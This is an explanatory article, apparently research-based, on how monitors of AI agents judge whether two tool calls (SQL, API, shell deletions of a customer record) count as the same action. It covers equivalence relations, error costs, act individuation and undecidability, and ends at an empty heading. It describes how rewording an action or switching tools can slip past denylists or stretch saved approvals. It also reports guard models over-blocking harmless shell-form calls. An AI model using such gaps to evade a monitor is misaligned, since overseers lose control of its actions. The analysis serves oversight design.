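# When two AI agent actions count as the same for oversight

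## What a monitor sees when an agent acts

An AI agent is software in which a large language model, a program trained to produce text, chooses what to do next and other programs carry it out. According to *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), popular agents share a model, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that manages prompts, calls and results. A tool can be anything the developer connects, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a database, or a company's billing service. A tool call is a single request by the agent to run something outside the model. Its effect is what it changes or reveals, such as a deleted file or a sent email.

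Tool calls can destroy or leak data, so developers often put a monitor between the agent and its tools. A monitor is a program, model or person that inspects the agent's actions and may allow, block, question or log them. Its rules cover kinds of action. For example, a company might forbid its agents to delete customer records. But the monitor receives a particular line of text, and most computer systems accept many different texts for the same result. A person or program therefore has to decide which texts count as the same action.

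### The path of a tool call

The language model only produces text. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, says the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the exchange between the application and the model into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, made up of a tool's name and its arguments, usually in JSON, a plain-text notation for labelled values. The application runs the matching code, sends the output back to the model, and receives either a final answer or another tool call.

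The agent software therefore has the complete request before anything happens, which makes it the obvious place to block an action. Tools that the model's provider runs on its own servers, such as web search, are an exception. According to Anthropic, these tools have usually finished their work by the time the customer's application sees the call. A monitor inside the application can then log the call but cannot stop it.

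The agent software sends the request to an interpreter, meaning whatever program gives the text its meaning. A shell replaces variables, file patterns and nested commands with their values, which programmers call shell expansion, before it starts a program. A web service hands the request to its own internal code. *The Path of a Query*, in the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL, describes how a database handles a statement. A parser checks the syntax and builds a tree from the statement, a rewrite system applies stored rules to the tree, a planner picks the most efficient way to get the result, and an executor fetches the rows. If the statement names a view, which is a virtual table, the rewrite system replaces it with the real tables underneath, so a monitor that reads only the statement may not see the name of the table that the database touches.

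Interpreters can keep logs, though an administrator may have to switch them on. PostgreSQL, for example, logs no statements by default, but an optional setting records every statement that changes data or the structure of tables. The server writes each entry after basic parsing has identified the statement's type. An entry for a deletion is good evidence that a client submitted it, but not that any row was deleted, because a deletion that matches no rows is still a valid statement.

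The operating system sits below the interpreter. Programs open files, start other programs and use the network through system calls, which are requests to the core of the operating system, and a monitor can record these without the agent's cooperation. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) ran agents inside isolated virtual machines and compared each agent's own log with the system calls. In one run, the agent had to find fabricated entries in a bibliography. One step appeared in the agent's log as a single piece of code, but the system calls showed that it made 35 connections to Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, to look up seven titles.

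More detail does not bring more understanding, though, because of what Zheng and colleagues call a "semantic gap". Application-level monitors capture the agent's intent and its choice of tool, system-level monitors capture processes and files, and neither kind can connect the two. Connecting them is harder when an action takes effect after a delay. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that adds an entry to the computer's job schedule and then exits. A monitor in the agent software records the new entry but misses the job when the scheduler starts it an hour later. A system-level monitor records the job, and can trace it back to the agent's process if it tracks files, but it cannot identify the exchange with the model that led to it.

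Finally, a monitor can observe the effect itself by inspecting the database, file or account afterwards. This is the most direct evidence, but it comes too late to block the action. In *Faramesh*, a design for authorizing agents' actions before they run, Fatmi (2026) objects that observability systems in general record effects after execution and cannot prevent them.

### Removing customer 4711

Suppose an agent has to remove customer record 4711 from a test database. It could send a statement in SQL, the standard language for working with databases. It could use the company's API, an interface through which programs request services from other programs. Or it could run a shell command that starts `psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line client, with the `-c` option. PostgreSQL's *PSQL(1)* explains that this option executes the command string that follows it.

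- SQL statement: `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 4711;`
- API request: `DELETE /v1/customers/4711`
- Shell command: `psql -c "DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 4711;"`

With the database on a separate server, a monitor would find roughly the following.

| Where the monitor looks | SQL statement | API request | Shell command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | A database tool with a statement | An API tool with a customer number | A shell tool with a line of text |
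| Interpreter | The database receives a `DELETE` | The web service receives a request | The shell starts `psql`; the database receives a `DELETE` |
| Operating system on the agent's machine | A connection to the database | A connection to the web service | A new process and a connection to the database |
| Effect | Row 4711 is gone | The customer is gone, perhaps with other changes | Row 4711 is gone |

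The SQL statement and the shell command look different in the agent software, where they belong to different tools, but the database receives the same text from both. Monitoring the operating system on the agent's machine doesn't help identify the deletion, because the operating system handles a network connection, and a connection used to delete a customer resembles one used to look up a phone number.

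The API request is the awkward case because it can do more than delete a record. For example, deleting a customer through the API of Stripe, a payments company, also immediately cancels any active subscriptions and removes the credit card details (*Delete a customer*). Stripe keeps the deleted customer retrievable so that others can trace its history, and it generates event records when the state of its data changes. A company's own API might likewise write an audit entry. A bare SQL statement that deletes a row from a customer table would ordinarily do none of this.

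A database can have side effects of its own. IBM's *Using the ON DELETE CASCADE Option* describes a setting that makes the database, when it deletes a row, also delete the rows in other tables that refer to it. Without this setting, the database by default refuses the deletion while such references exist. The same delete statement could therefore remove one row, remove fifty, or fail, and a monitor can't tell which from the statement's text.

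The three routes overlap but are not identical, so a definition of sameness has to take account of what the rule is for. They are plausibly the same action under a rule that protects the customer list, but under a rule about subscriptions, the API request differs from the other two.

### Prohibitions, approvals and searches

Monitors need a notion of sameness for at least three jobs. One is to extend a prohibition to other wordings of the forbidden action. The usual tool is a denylist, a list of patterns for actions that the monitor always blocks; an allowlist contains patterns for actions that it always permits. *AgentNLQ* (2026), a system that turns questions in ordinary language into SQL, uses a simple denylist to block nine types of statement, including insert, update, delete and drop. This design is reasonable if the agent can reach the data only through SQL. If the agent also has a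 company API and a shell, the prohibition must cover those too, and *SecureGARD* (2026) points out that equivalent tools often have different names and argument formats.

Another job is to reuse an earlier approval. People tire of approving the same thing, so Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again" and saves it as a rule for future sessions. This is convenient and fairly harmless for a command that runs a project's tests. But if someone approves the removal of customer 4711 this way, it is unclear whether the approval also covers the same removal through `psql`, or the removal of customer 4712.

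The remaining job is to find or count actions in a log. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026), a study of agents that write SQL, counted data-changing statements across 6,416 transcripts by looking for keywords such as `INSERT` and `DELETE` at the start of a statement. The count includes calls that the tool rejected, so it measures what the model attempted. A count from the database's log would measure what reached the server. If the agent removed a customer through a web service, neither count would include that action.

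A monitor makes a missed match when it treats two equivalent actions as different. For example, the denylist contains `DELETE FROM customers`, but the agent deletes the customer through the API instead. A monitor makes a false match when it treats two different actions as equivalent. PostgreSQL's *DELETE(7)* notes that a `DELETE` without a `WHERE` clause removes every row in the table. A monitor that compared only the verb and the table's name would mistake `DELETE FROM customers;` for the removal that somebody approved earlier, and would let the agent empty the table.

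Whether a missed match or a false match is worse depends on what the comparison is used for. With a prohibition, a missed match lets the forbidden action through, while a false match only blocks legitimate work. With a saved approval, a false match is worse because it lets an action run that nobody agreed to, while a missed match only means asking for approval again. In a log search, missed matches produce an undercount and false matches an overcount. A cautious designer should therefore match broadly when blocking actions and narrowly when permitting them, and no single definition of "the same" is likely to suit both.

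Monitors that are language models have this problem too. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) took tool calls from existing safety tests, rewrote each one as Python code and as a shell command without changing the action or its context, and tested eleven such monitors on the different versions. The change hardly affected general-purpose models from the leading laboratories. But on one set of tests, four of five smaller models built to guard agents blocked far more harmless actions when they were written as shell commands, with increases of 21 to 47 percentage points. One of the four, TS-Guard, went from wrongly blocking 7.8% of harmless actions to 29%. The fifth model, StepGuard, held steady, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger had tested too few guards to say why. Three of the four that shifted also judged the original calls poorly, so their results are better evidence of instability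 than of how a good guard would behave.

A forty-line parser that turned the rewritten calls back into their original format removed the effect entirely. This was bound to work because the rewriting was designed to be reversible. A similar parser may not work on code that an agent composes freely.

### Groups of equivalent actions

In mathematics, an equivalence relation is a rule of sameness with three properties: everything is the same as itself; if A is the same as B, then B is the same as A; and if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. "Leaves the customer table in the same state" is an equivalence relation, provided both actions start from the same database. "Looks similar" lacks the third property because small differences add up, so A may resemble B and B may resemble C while A and C have little in common.

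An equivalence relation sorts actions into groups. If a program can compute a single representative for each group, called its canonical form, it can tell whether two actions are equivalent by checking whether their representatives are identical. Fatmi gives an example of three requests to send an email that list their fields in different orders. One also has a stray space after the message and an empty extra field. His program reduces all three to the same record and computes one hash from it, a short fingerprint that is easy to store and compare.

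Even this example requires a decision about meaning. Dropping a trailing space is harmless in an email, but it could turn a password or file name into a different one. The example also involves only one tool, whose requests always have a recipient, a subject and a body. Bringing an SQL statement and an API request to a common representative is much harder.

A sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a program can reach, avoids some of this work. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the sandbox determines what the agent can technically do, and a separate approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent by default has no network access and, on a user's own machine, can write only to the current workspace. These limits hold however the agent words its commands, but they are coarse. An agent that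 can reach the customer database can read record 4711 or delete it over the same connection, and a limit on network addresses cannot allow one and block the other.

### Why wordings differ

Computer systems allow aliases, which are second names for the same thing, such as a short name for a long command. An alias can make a rule fail without anyone intending it. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code rule that names a model by the alias `opus` does not match a call that gives the model's full identifier. Obfuscation, by contrast, means deliberately rewriting a command or program to hide what it does while preserving its effect.

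An agent's wording can also vary between runs of the same task, because a language model normally picks each word partly at random. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office-type tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order in which the agents used their tools scored 0.87 across repeated runs, and the arguments they supplied scored 0.69. The variation in arguments was not significantly related to whether the agent succeeded, and much of it was trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another for a search that ignores capital letters. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, and Yagubyan used a setting that allows a lot of randomness.

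Newer models still vary in how they carry out the same task. Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each and compared the programs, files and network hosts that each run used. With GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model from July 2026, repeated runs of one task had an average similarity of 0.60, against 0.30 for sets that mixed in a different task. On the bibliography task, which they ran with another model, all three runs passed every test, but two never used `curl`, a common program for fetching web pages, and the third used it 32 times.

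Some of these differences go beyond wording. The third run also contacted two search engines that the others did not, a difference in what the agent did that may well be relevant to a monitor. An innocent agent produces both kinds of variation at once, so a monitor has to tell them apart even when the agent isn't disguising anything.

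## What it means for two actions to be the same

A monitor needs a definition of "the same action" to tell a change of wording from a change of action, and published definitions differ a good deal. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), a language model checks whether two tool calls name the same tool, whether their values mean the same thing ("NYC" and "New York", for example), and whether the user would get the same result. *AgentLens* (2026), which compares the steps of different coding agents, uses a looser definition. It can count two terminal commands as the same step if both belong to one functional group, such as search commands, and shared words make up more than half of all the words in the two commands.

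Under the first definition, deleting customer 4711 with an SQL statement and with an API request would probably count as different actions, because the tools have different names. That may be wrong for a rule that protects customer records. It helps to state the possible definitions exactly before asking which job each one suits.

### Six relations

Let *s* be the state of the system just before an action starts, including the files, database contents, the shell's variables and current directory, the user's permissions and the clock. The result of an action in *s* is the state it leaves behind and anything it outputs. The result includes output because an action that only reads a file may reveal a secret without changing anything.

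| Relation | Two actions are equivalent when | Example of an equivalent pair |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | They have the same characters in the same order | `cat notes.txt`, sent twice |
| Identical parsed form | The interpreter builds the same tree from both | `SELECT name FROM customers` and `select name from customers` |
| Identical arguments after expansion | In the present state, the shell starts the same program with the same arguments | `cat "$F"` and `cat notes.txt`, while the variable `F` holds `notes.txt` |
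| Identical behavior from every starting state | They have the same result in every state | `head notes.txt` and `head -n 10 notes.txt`, because `head` prints ten lines by default |
| Identical effect from the present state | They have the same result in the present state | `DELETE FROM customers;` and `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 4711;`, while 4711 is the only customer |
| Identical in everything a policy looks at | In every state, their results agree in whatever the policy looks at | Deleting customer 4711 with and without an entry in an audit log, for a policy that looks only at the customer table |

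Each relation counts two actions as the same when something extracted from both, such as the characters, the tree or the result, is identical. Any relation defined this way is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so it is an equivalence relation.

Similarity scores don't guarantee that two actions match each other when both match a third. *AgentLens* also matches two steps if they read or edit regions of the same file that overlap by at least 30%. Lines 1 to 10 overlap that much with lines 8 to 17, and lines 8 to 17 with lines 15 to 24, but the first and last regions share no lines. This does little harm in an evaluation that compares how agents work, but a monitor that extended an approval along such a chain could allow an action very different from the one somebody approved.

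One relation is stricter than another if every pair of actions that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Identical text is the strictest, provided that the same interpreter reads both actions with the same settings. Identical text then implies identical parsed form, which implies identical behavior from every starting state, which implies identical effect from the present state.

Identical parsed form also implies identical arguments after expansion, but identical arguments and identical behavior don't imply each other. `cat "$F"` and `cat notes.txt` have the same arguments today but will behave differently if someone changes `F` to another file. The two `head` commands behave alike in every state, but their arguments always differ. Identical arguments normally imply an identical effect from the present state. The exception is a command whose expansion has its own effects, since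 a shell runs nested commands to fill in their output.

Strictly identical behavior is almost impossible to achieve. Many shells keep a history of typed commands, so `head notes.txt` and `head -n 10 notes.txt` leave different histories. Calling the two commands equivalent requires leaving the history out of the comparison, which is already a decision about what matters. The sixth relation makes that decision explicit.

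A language model that judges sameness may stay near the strict end of the range. In a test from *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has long since superseded, sorted pairs of tool calls by whether one implies the other. It labelled all 695 pairs with different tools as contradictions. By that standard, deleting customer 4711 through SQL would contradict deleting the same customer through the API. The model also labelled 2.3% of the 1,602 pairs with identical tools and arguments as contradictions.

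### What a policy looks at

For a policy P, let O_P be a function that takes a result and keeps only what P looks at. Actions *a* and *b* are equivalent for P if

`O_P(result of a in s) = O_P(result of b in s) for every state s`

Suppose a database holds customers 4710, 4711 and 4712, and a policy depends only on the list of customer numbers. O_P returns 4710 and 4712 whether the agent deletes customer 4711 with a SQL statement or an API request. If the policy also depends on subscriptions, and the company's API cancels a deleted customer's subscription as Stripe's does, the two results differ because the SQL statement leaves the subscription active.

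The words "for every state" make this definition demanding. According to IBM's documentation, a database may block the deletion of a row while other tables refer to it. Suppose the API clears such references first and the SQL statement does not. In a state with one outstanding reference, the API request removes customer 4711 and the SQL statement fails. The two actions are then not equivalent even under the policy that depends only on customer numbers, although they have the same effect in nearly every case that arises in practice. A designer can restrict the formula to states without such references, but the monitor must then check that the restriction holds whenever it relies on the equivalence.

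A policy that checks more of an action's result can distinguish more actions. If Q checks everything P checks and more, any two actions that are equivalent for Q are also equivalent for P. If a policy checks the whole result, two actions are equivalent only when they behave identically from every starting state, and if it checks nothing, all actions are equivalent. Two actions that have the same effect from the present state may not be equivalent for a policy, because the formula also covers other states, but the policy would not distinguish them in the present state.

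The formula is exact, but O_P is difficult to choose. Somebody has to decide in advance which consequences matter, and the monitor will miss dangerous differences in any consequence they leave out. Whether a program can determine at all that two actions are the same is a separate problem, covered by the theory of undecidability.

### Inclusion

A prohibition on deleting customer 4711 should also stop an action that deletes the customer and sends out a newsletter. This action is not equivalent to the deletion alone if emails count as effects under the policy, but the extra email does not make the deletion any more acceptable. The test for a prohibition should therefore be inclusion, meaning that the new action has the forbidden effects, possibly among others.

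Write E(*a*, *s*) for the set of effects that action *a* has in state *s*. Then *b* falls under a prohibition of *a* if

`E(a, s) ⊆ E(b, s)`

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. This relation carries along a chain, but it has a direction. Emptying the customer table includes the removal of customer 4711, and the removal of customer 4711 does not include emptying the table. If inclusion holds both ways, the effects are identical, so equivalence is a special case of it.

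Canonical forms are of limited use for prohibitions. A monitor can use a hash like the one Fatmi computes for an email request to check whether two requests reduce to the same record, but not whether one action contains another. The hash of "delete and send a newsletter" has no visible relation to the hash of "delete", so the monitor needs a list of effects that it can search.

*RC-GRPO* (2026), a method for training agents that call tools, uses both equality and inclusion to score an agent. One part of the score checks whether the agent's final state is identical to a reference state, since different sequences of calls can lead to the same valid outcome. Another part checks whether the agent made every required call with at least the required arguments, and ignores anything extra. An agent that made all the required calls and then deleted an unrelated file would get full marks on the second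 part, and only the comparison of final states would reveal the deletion.

An approval, by contrast, also covers an action that does only part of what was approved. If someone has approved the deletion of customers 4711 and 4712, an agent that deletes only 4711 stays within the approval. In *DelegationBench*, a study of when agents should ask before they act (Pochampally, 2026), two reviewers compared 200 tool calls with the action that each scenario proposed. Six of the calls were narrower or safer than the proposal, and both reviewers judged all six to be safer but not equivalent. A monitor that required equivalence would have asked the user about all six.

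An action with fewer effects isn't always safer. Suppose someone approves an action that backs up a record and then deletes it. Under a naive inclusion rule, the approval also covers deleting the record without the backup, because that has strictly fewer effects. The rule counts the backup as just another effect, when its purpose is to cancel the harm of the deletion. A policy based on lost information would not extend the approval to the shortened action, because that action loses the record and the approved one loses nothing.

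### The comparison ladder for web addresses

Engineers faced the same choices with web addresses long before AI agents existed. Two addresses can lead to the same page, and browsers, caches and access controls need to detect when they do. RFC 3986, the internet standard that defines the syntax of web addresses and similar identifiers, has a section on this problem.

Berners-Lee and colleagues (2005), in *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)*, the text of that standard, start from the natural definition that two addresses are equivalent when they identify the same resource. They then set it aside as impractical, because a program would need full knowledge or control of both resources to apply it. Programs compare the addresses themselves, with whatever extra rules they know, and so there are "many application-dependent versions of equivalence". The standard arranges the methods as a ladder with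 four rungs:

1. Compare the two addresses character by character.
2. Apply the general syntax. Capital letters make no difference in a host name, a program can decode characters that never needed encoding, and the path `/a/./b/../b/c` reduces to `/a/b/c`.
3. Apply the rules of the particular scheme. For `http`, an empty path means the same as `/`, and port 80 is the default, so stating it changes nothing.
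4. Use what a program has observed. If a web crawler finds that an address redirects to one that differs only in a final slash, it will probably treat the two as equivalent from then on.

Each rung takes more processing and misses fewer matches. The ladder corresponds fairly well to the relations for agent actions. The bottom rung is identical text, and the second is close to identical parsed form. The third relies on general knowledge of how the interpreter behaves, which can establish identical behavior from every state. The top rung is riskier because it generalizes from a result in one state. Berners-Lee and colleagues therefore allow it only when the outcome and the common conventions of the scheme both clearly indicate equivalence.

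No comparison method eliminates missed matches. Someone who owns two domain names can serve the same page from both, and nothing in the addresses would reveal it. Comparing the text of two addresses can prove that they are equivalent, but not that they lead to different things. Under the standard, comparison methods should therefore minimize missed matches "while strictly avoiding false positives" (false matches). This priority makes sense for a browser's store of saved pages, because after a missed match the browser downloads a page it already had, while after a false match it shows the wrong page.

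### What each error costs

The preference in RFC 3986 for missed matches over false ones suits systems that grant something on a match, as Thaler (2013) points out in *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes*, published by the Internet Architecture Board, an oversight body for internet standards. In a system that denies something on a match, a missed match is the worse error because it lets through what should be blocked.

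| | The system grants access on a match | The system denies access on a match |
|---|---|---|
| False match | Someone gets access they should not have | The system blocks legitimate use |
| Missed match | The system blocks legitimate use | Someone gets access they should not have |

Thaler notes that unauthorized access is almost always worse than wrongly denied access. Using web addresses in a denylist can therefore be a problem even when the comparison follows the standard exactly, because the standard tolerates missed matches to avoid false ones, and a missed match in a denylist lets through something that should be blocked. Missed matches can also be the worse error outside security. Masinter's later draft on internationalized addresses mentions cache invalidation, in which a program discards stored copies that are out of date. A missed match there leaves an outdated copy in use, which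 the draft rates as more harmful than a false match.

A monitor may need to be much surer that two actions are equivalent when it reuses an approval than when it enforces a prohibition. If *p* is the probability that they are equivalent, treating them as a match does less harm on average when *p* times the harm of a missed match exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of a false match. Suppose that for a prohibition a missed match is 99 times as harmful as a false one. The monitor should then declare a match whenever *p* is above 1%. If the ratio is reversed for a reused approval, it should declare a match only when *p* is above 99%. The ratio of 99 is made up, but any large ratio leaves a wide range of uncertain cases in which a prohibition should match and an approval should not, so a single yes-or-no answer for each pair of actions can't serve both purposes.

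Caution with approvals can also lead to rejecting calls that carry out the intended action. In Pochampally's study, ten models carried out tasks with simulated tools. A strict rule that required every argument to match the intended action accepted only 600 of 1,011 calls to the right tool. Working from their sample, the two reviewers estimated that 93.9% and 96.0% of calls carried out the intended action. Most of the calls the strict rule rejected therefore differed from the intended action only in format.

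The gap was at least as wide after a user had said yes. Both reviewers judged that all 40 calls they checked at that stage did what was intended, while the strict rule accepted 56 of 122. A monitor built on that rule would have prompted the user again for more than half of the calls. A looser rule that standardized formats accepted 100 of the 122, but Pochampally designed it after seeing the data, so it might do worse on new calls. The reviewers came from Pochampally's lab, but they didn't know which model had made a call or how the strict rule had scored it.

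Errors can also arise when each part of a system compares consistently but the parts disagree. Thaler describes a company whose records treat two account names as different because one has a suffix, and an outside service that ignores the suffix. The company issues a pass for one account, and the service accepts it for the other. Similarly, a monitor may approve an agent's call under one notion of sameness, and the tool may carry it out under another. Thaler advises that a system which both allows and denies should avoid identifiers that have no single agreed method of comparison, such as human names. Free-form shell commands seem to have the same problem, because a monitor may interpret a command differently from the shell.

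### Hard cases

The command `rm -r build` removes a folder called `build` from the current directory. The folder might hold files that a compiler can regenerate in a minute in one project, and handwritten scripts in another. The command's text and its behavior as a function of the starting state are the same in both projects, but the starting states differ. None of the six relations can be used to distinguish these cases, because each compares two actions from the same state. An approval saved only as the command's text would carry over from the first project to the second.

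Thaler treats this as a problem of scope. The name `localhost` refers to a different machine for each user, and "alice" may identify one person inside a company and nobody outside it. The usual remedy is to store the name together with its context, as in "alice@example.com". For `rm -r build`, that would mean storing the full path of the directory. What a name refers to can also change over time. If an employee called Bob leaves and the company gives his email address to a new Bob, a standing approval to send reports to the first Bob now covers the second.

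A dry run lists what a command would do without doing it. In the version-control program Git, `git clean -f` deletes files that Git doesn't track, and `git clean -n` only lists them. The commands differ by one letter, so a monitor that measures textual similarity would probably match them. Under a policy about deletion, the dry run is equivalent to doing nothing, but under a policy about confidentiality it isn't, because it prints file names. If Git currently tracks every file in the directory, both commands do nothing and print nothing, so they have the same effect. But `git clean -f` would delete any untracked file added later, so an approval based on that equivalence might no longer be safe the next day.

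Reading a file and copying it both leave the original unchanged, so a rule against altering the file treats them the same. But reading puts the contents into the output, where the agent and its model can use them, without creating a second file. Copying creates a second file and may show the agent nothing, but if the copy is in a public folder, everyone else can see the contents. A confidentiality policy therefore has to be based on who can see the contents after the action, which can't be determined from the command's name or the state of the original file.

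Whether deletion with a backup counts as deletion depends on the reason for the rule. If the rule requires the record to stay in the customer table, deleting it breaks the rule even with a backup. If the rule is meant to keep the company from losing data, deletion with a backup is allowed, at least if the backup works. And if the rule requires the company to erase somebody's personal data, plain deletion is enough, but keeping a backup breaks the rule because the company still has the data.

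Pochampally's example is an instruction to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the Trash, which keeps it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to comply, but deleting it permanently is a different action because it cannot be undone. When an action was irreversible, the share of trials in which the ten models chose to act fell by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of the paired scenarios also differed in other ways, so reversibility may not explain the whole drop.

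Suppose an agent sends the same request to pay a supplier 50 euros twice. The two requests are the same by all six relations, but the supplier receives 100 euros instead of 50. The relations only sort actions into kinds, so a payment rule also has to count how many times an action occurs. Deleting customer 4711 twice does no such harm, because there is nothing left to delete the second time. Programmers call an action idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

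Fatmi makes single execution the default. Once an action has run, the system marks its hash as used and refuses an identical request unless the policy explicitly allows repeats. This protects against double payment, but it would also block a second, legitimate payment of 50 euros to the same supplier, because the two requests look identical. Putting the invoice number into the request would solve both problems, because two otherwise identical requests would then match only if they were for the same invoice.

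### One act or several

Philosophers have long disagreed about how to count acts. In G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man moves his arm to work a pump, which replenishes a house's water supply with poisoned water and so poisons the people inside. Anscombe asks whether he performs four actions or one. In a passage that Pfeifer quotes at length in *Actions and Other Events* (1989), she answers that there is one action, moving the arm up and down, and that in these circumstances it is also operating the pump, replenishing the supply and poisoning the household. Donald Davidson held the same view. In his example, someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler, which Davidson counts as one act with four descriptions. He also proposed a test, which Pfeifer examines, that two events are the same if and only if they have exactly the same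 causes and effects.

Alvin Goldman disagreed, defining an act as a particular agent's having a particular property at a particular time, so that a difference in any of the three makes a different act. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are different properties, so they are two acts. In *Action and Crime* (1994), Goldman supports this with the case of Ned, whose piano playing puts Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly in another room. If putting Dolly to sleep were the same act as playing the piano, then putting Dolly to sleep would have woken Molly, which seems false. He also argues that we alert a prowler by turning on a light, but we don't turn on a light by alerting a prowler, whereas identity would hold in both directions.

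The legal philosopher Michael Moore, who defends the single-act view, argues that the troublesome sentences are true and only sound odd, because they repeat information. Goldman answers that nothing in the sentence about Dolly and Molly is repeated. Pfeifer, who sides with Davidson, denies that the relation expressed by "by" always holds in only one direction. Critics of Goldman's view also find it absurd that one tender kiss on the cheek should amount to several acts. Goldman replies that there is still only one act of kissing, along with one of kissing tenderly and one of kissing on the cheek.

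Suppose an agent deletes customer 4711 through an API that also cancels the customer's subscription, and leave aside whether software acts in the philosophers' sense. Anscombe and Davidson would count one act, which can be described as sending a request, deleting a customer or canceling a subscription. Goldman would count three: the agent sends the request, by doing so deletes the customer, and by deleting the customer cancels the subscription. If a user approved only the deletion, Goldman could say that the cancellation is a separate act the user didn't approve. Davidson would have to say that the user approved the act under one description but not under another. In practice, on either view, the approval needs to record which description the user saw.

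The dispute affects how actions are counted, but it doesn't decide which of the six relations a monitor should use. An SQL deletion on Monday and an API deletion on Tuesday are two occurrences on any view, and the relations only determine whether they are of the same kind. On counting, Goldman argues that someone who kills two people with a single shot commits two offenses. By the same reasoning, a single SQL statement that removes fifty customers contains fifty deletions. But he accepts that courts sometimes need to group acts, since nobody should be punished for both battery and aggravated battery for one punch. He therefore treats everything that results from one basic bodily movement as a unit. An auditor could likewise group log entries from the agent software, the shell and the database under the tool call that produced them, and count the deletions separately.

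Counting actions by intuition would be unwise. In experiments by the philosopher Joseph Ulatowski, people distinguished between actions differently depending on whether the outcomes were morally good or bad. A reviewer might therefore count the same log entries differently after learning that a deletion had hurt somebody.

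## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves possible

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Whether two programs behave identically is one such problem. Theorems of this kind are correct, but they do not establish the conclusion that several 2026 papers draw from them, that no monitor can reliably govern what agents do.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

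The halting problem is to determine, from a program and its input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. The proof that no algorithm can solve it goes back to Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). Suppose a program D always gave the correct answer. Someone could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If D outputs "stops", G loops forever, and if D outputs "runs forever", G stops. When G runs on its own text, either output from D is wrong, so D can't exist.

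Half of the problem is solvable, because if a program eventually stops, running it for long enough will confirm that. But a program that is still running after an hour might stop in the next second or never. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), a paper about checking code written by AI assistants, compares this to waiting for a kettle, which can confirm that it boils but not that it never will.

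Rice's theorem, from *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953), extends the result to every property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program computes. No general method can determine from a program's text whether it has such a property. It is easy to check whether a script contains the letters `rm`, which is a property of its text, but no method can determine for every script whether it ever deletes `notes.txt`. If M is any program that only calculates, then a script that runs M and then deletes `notes.txt` will delete the file exactly when M stops. A perfect detector of scripts that delete the file would therefore solve the halting problem.

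### Equivalence of programs that always stop

Endless loops are not the only source of the difficulty. Equivalence is undecidable even for programs that always stop, as the following proof shows.

1. Take any program M with a fixed input.
2. Let P be a program that receives a number *n*, runs M for *n* steps, and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise.
3. Let Q be a program that receives *n*, ignores it, and returns 0.
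4. P and Q both stop for every *n*, since P gives up on M after *n* steps.
5. If M never stops, P returns 0 for every *n*, so P and Q are equivalent. If M stops after 5,000 steps, P and Q agree up to *n* = 4,999 and differ from 5,000 onwards.
6. P and Q are therefore equivalent exactly when M never stops. An algorithm that decided equivalence for programs that always stop would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

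A monitor could still discover that P and Q differ by trying *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For programs that always stop, such a search can confirm every difference, but no search can confirm every equivalence. For programs that may run forever, no procedure can confirm every difference, and none can confirm every equivalence. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) places that version of the problem in a harder class than the halting problem.

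Rice had already noted that restricting the theorem to functions that always return a value does not remove the undecidability. Restricting it further to the primitive recursive functions does not remove it either. These are roughly the functions that a program can compute if it fixes the number of rounds of every loop before the loop starts. P is such a program, because it runs M for at most *n* steps.

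A short, harmless-looking program can be this hard to judge. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and performs a forbidden operation only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026. Test runs of up to a million steps found nothing wrong, but a proof that the program is safe would also prove the conjecture.

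### Cohen's result on viruses

Computer security researchers found the same limit in the 1980s. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose a detector could always tell whether a program is a virus. A program could then run the detector on itself and infect other programs only if the detector returns "not a virus", so either result would be wrong.

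Cohen used the same trick to prove that the equivalence of two versions of a program is undecidable. Each version runs a supposed equivalence checker on the pair. If the checker finds them equivalent, one version prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If it finds them different, neither prints anything, and they behave the same.

Equivalence remains undecidable even if a monitor's code is kept secret. Secrecy would block Cohen's construction, in which the program has to contain the detector it defeats, but the proof with P and Q does not use the checker's code.

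Cohen also pointed out that some scheme can be found to detect any particular virus, even though every scheme misses some virus. The theorem rules out a single detector that works for all programs, but a monitor usually needs much less than that. Some of the difficulty also comes from Cohen's definition, which counts a compiler that compiles a new version of itself as a virus. An earlier text, *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), notes that two versions can have equivalent viral effects and slightly different side effects. Such versions are equivalent for a policy about infection, but not in their whole behavior.

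### Canonical forms

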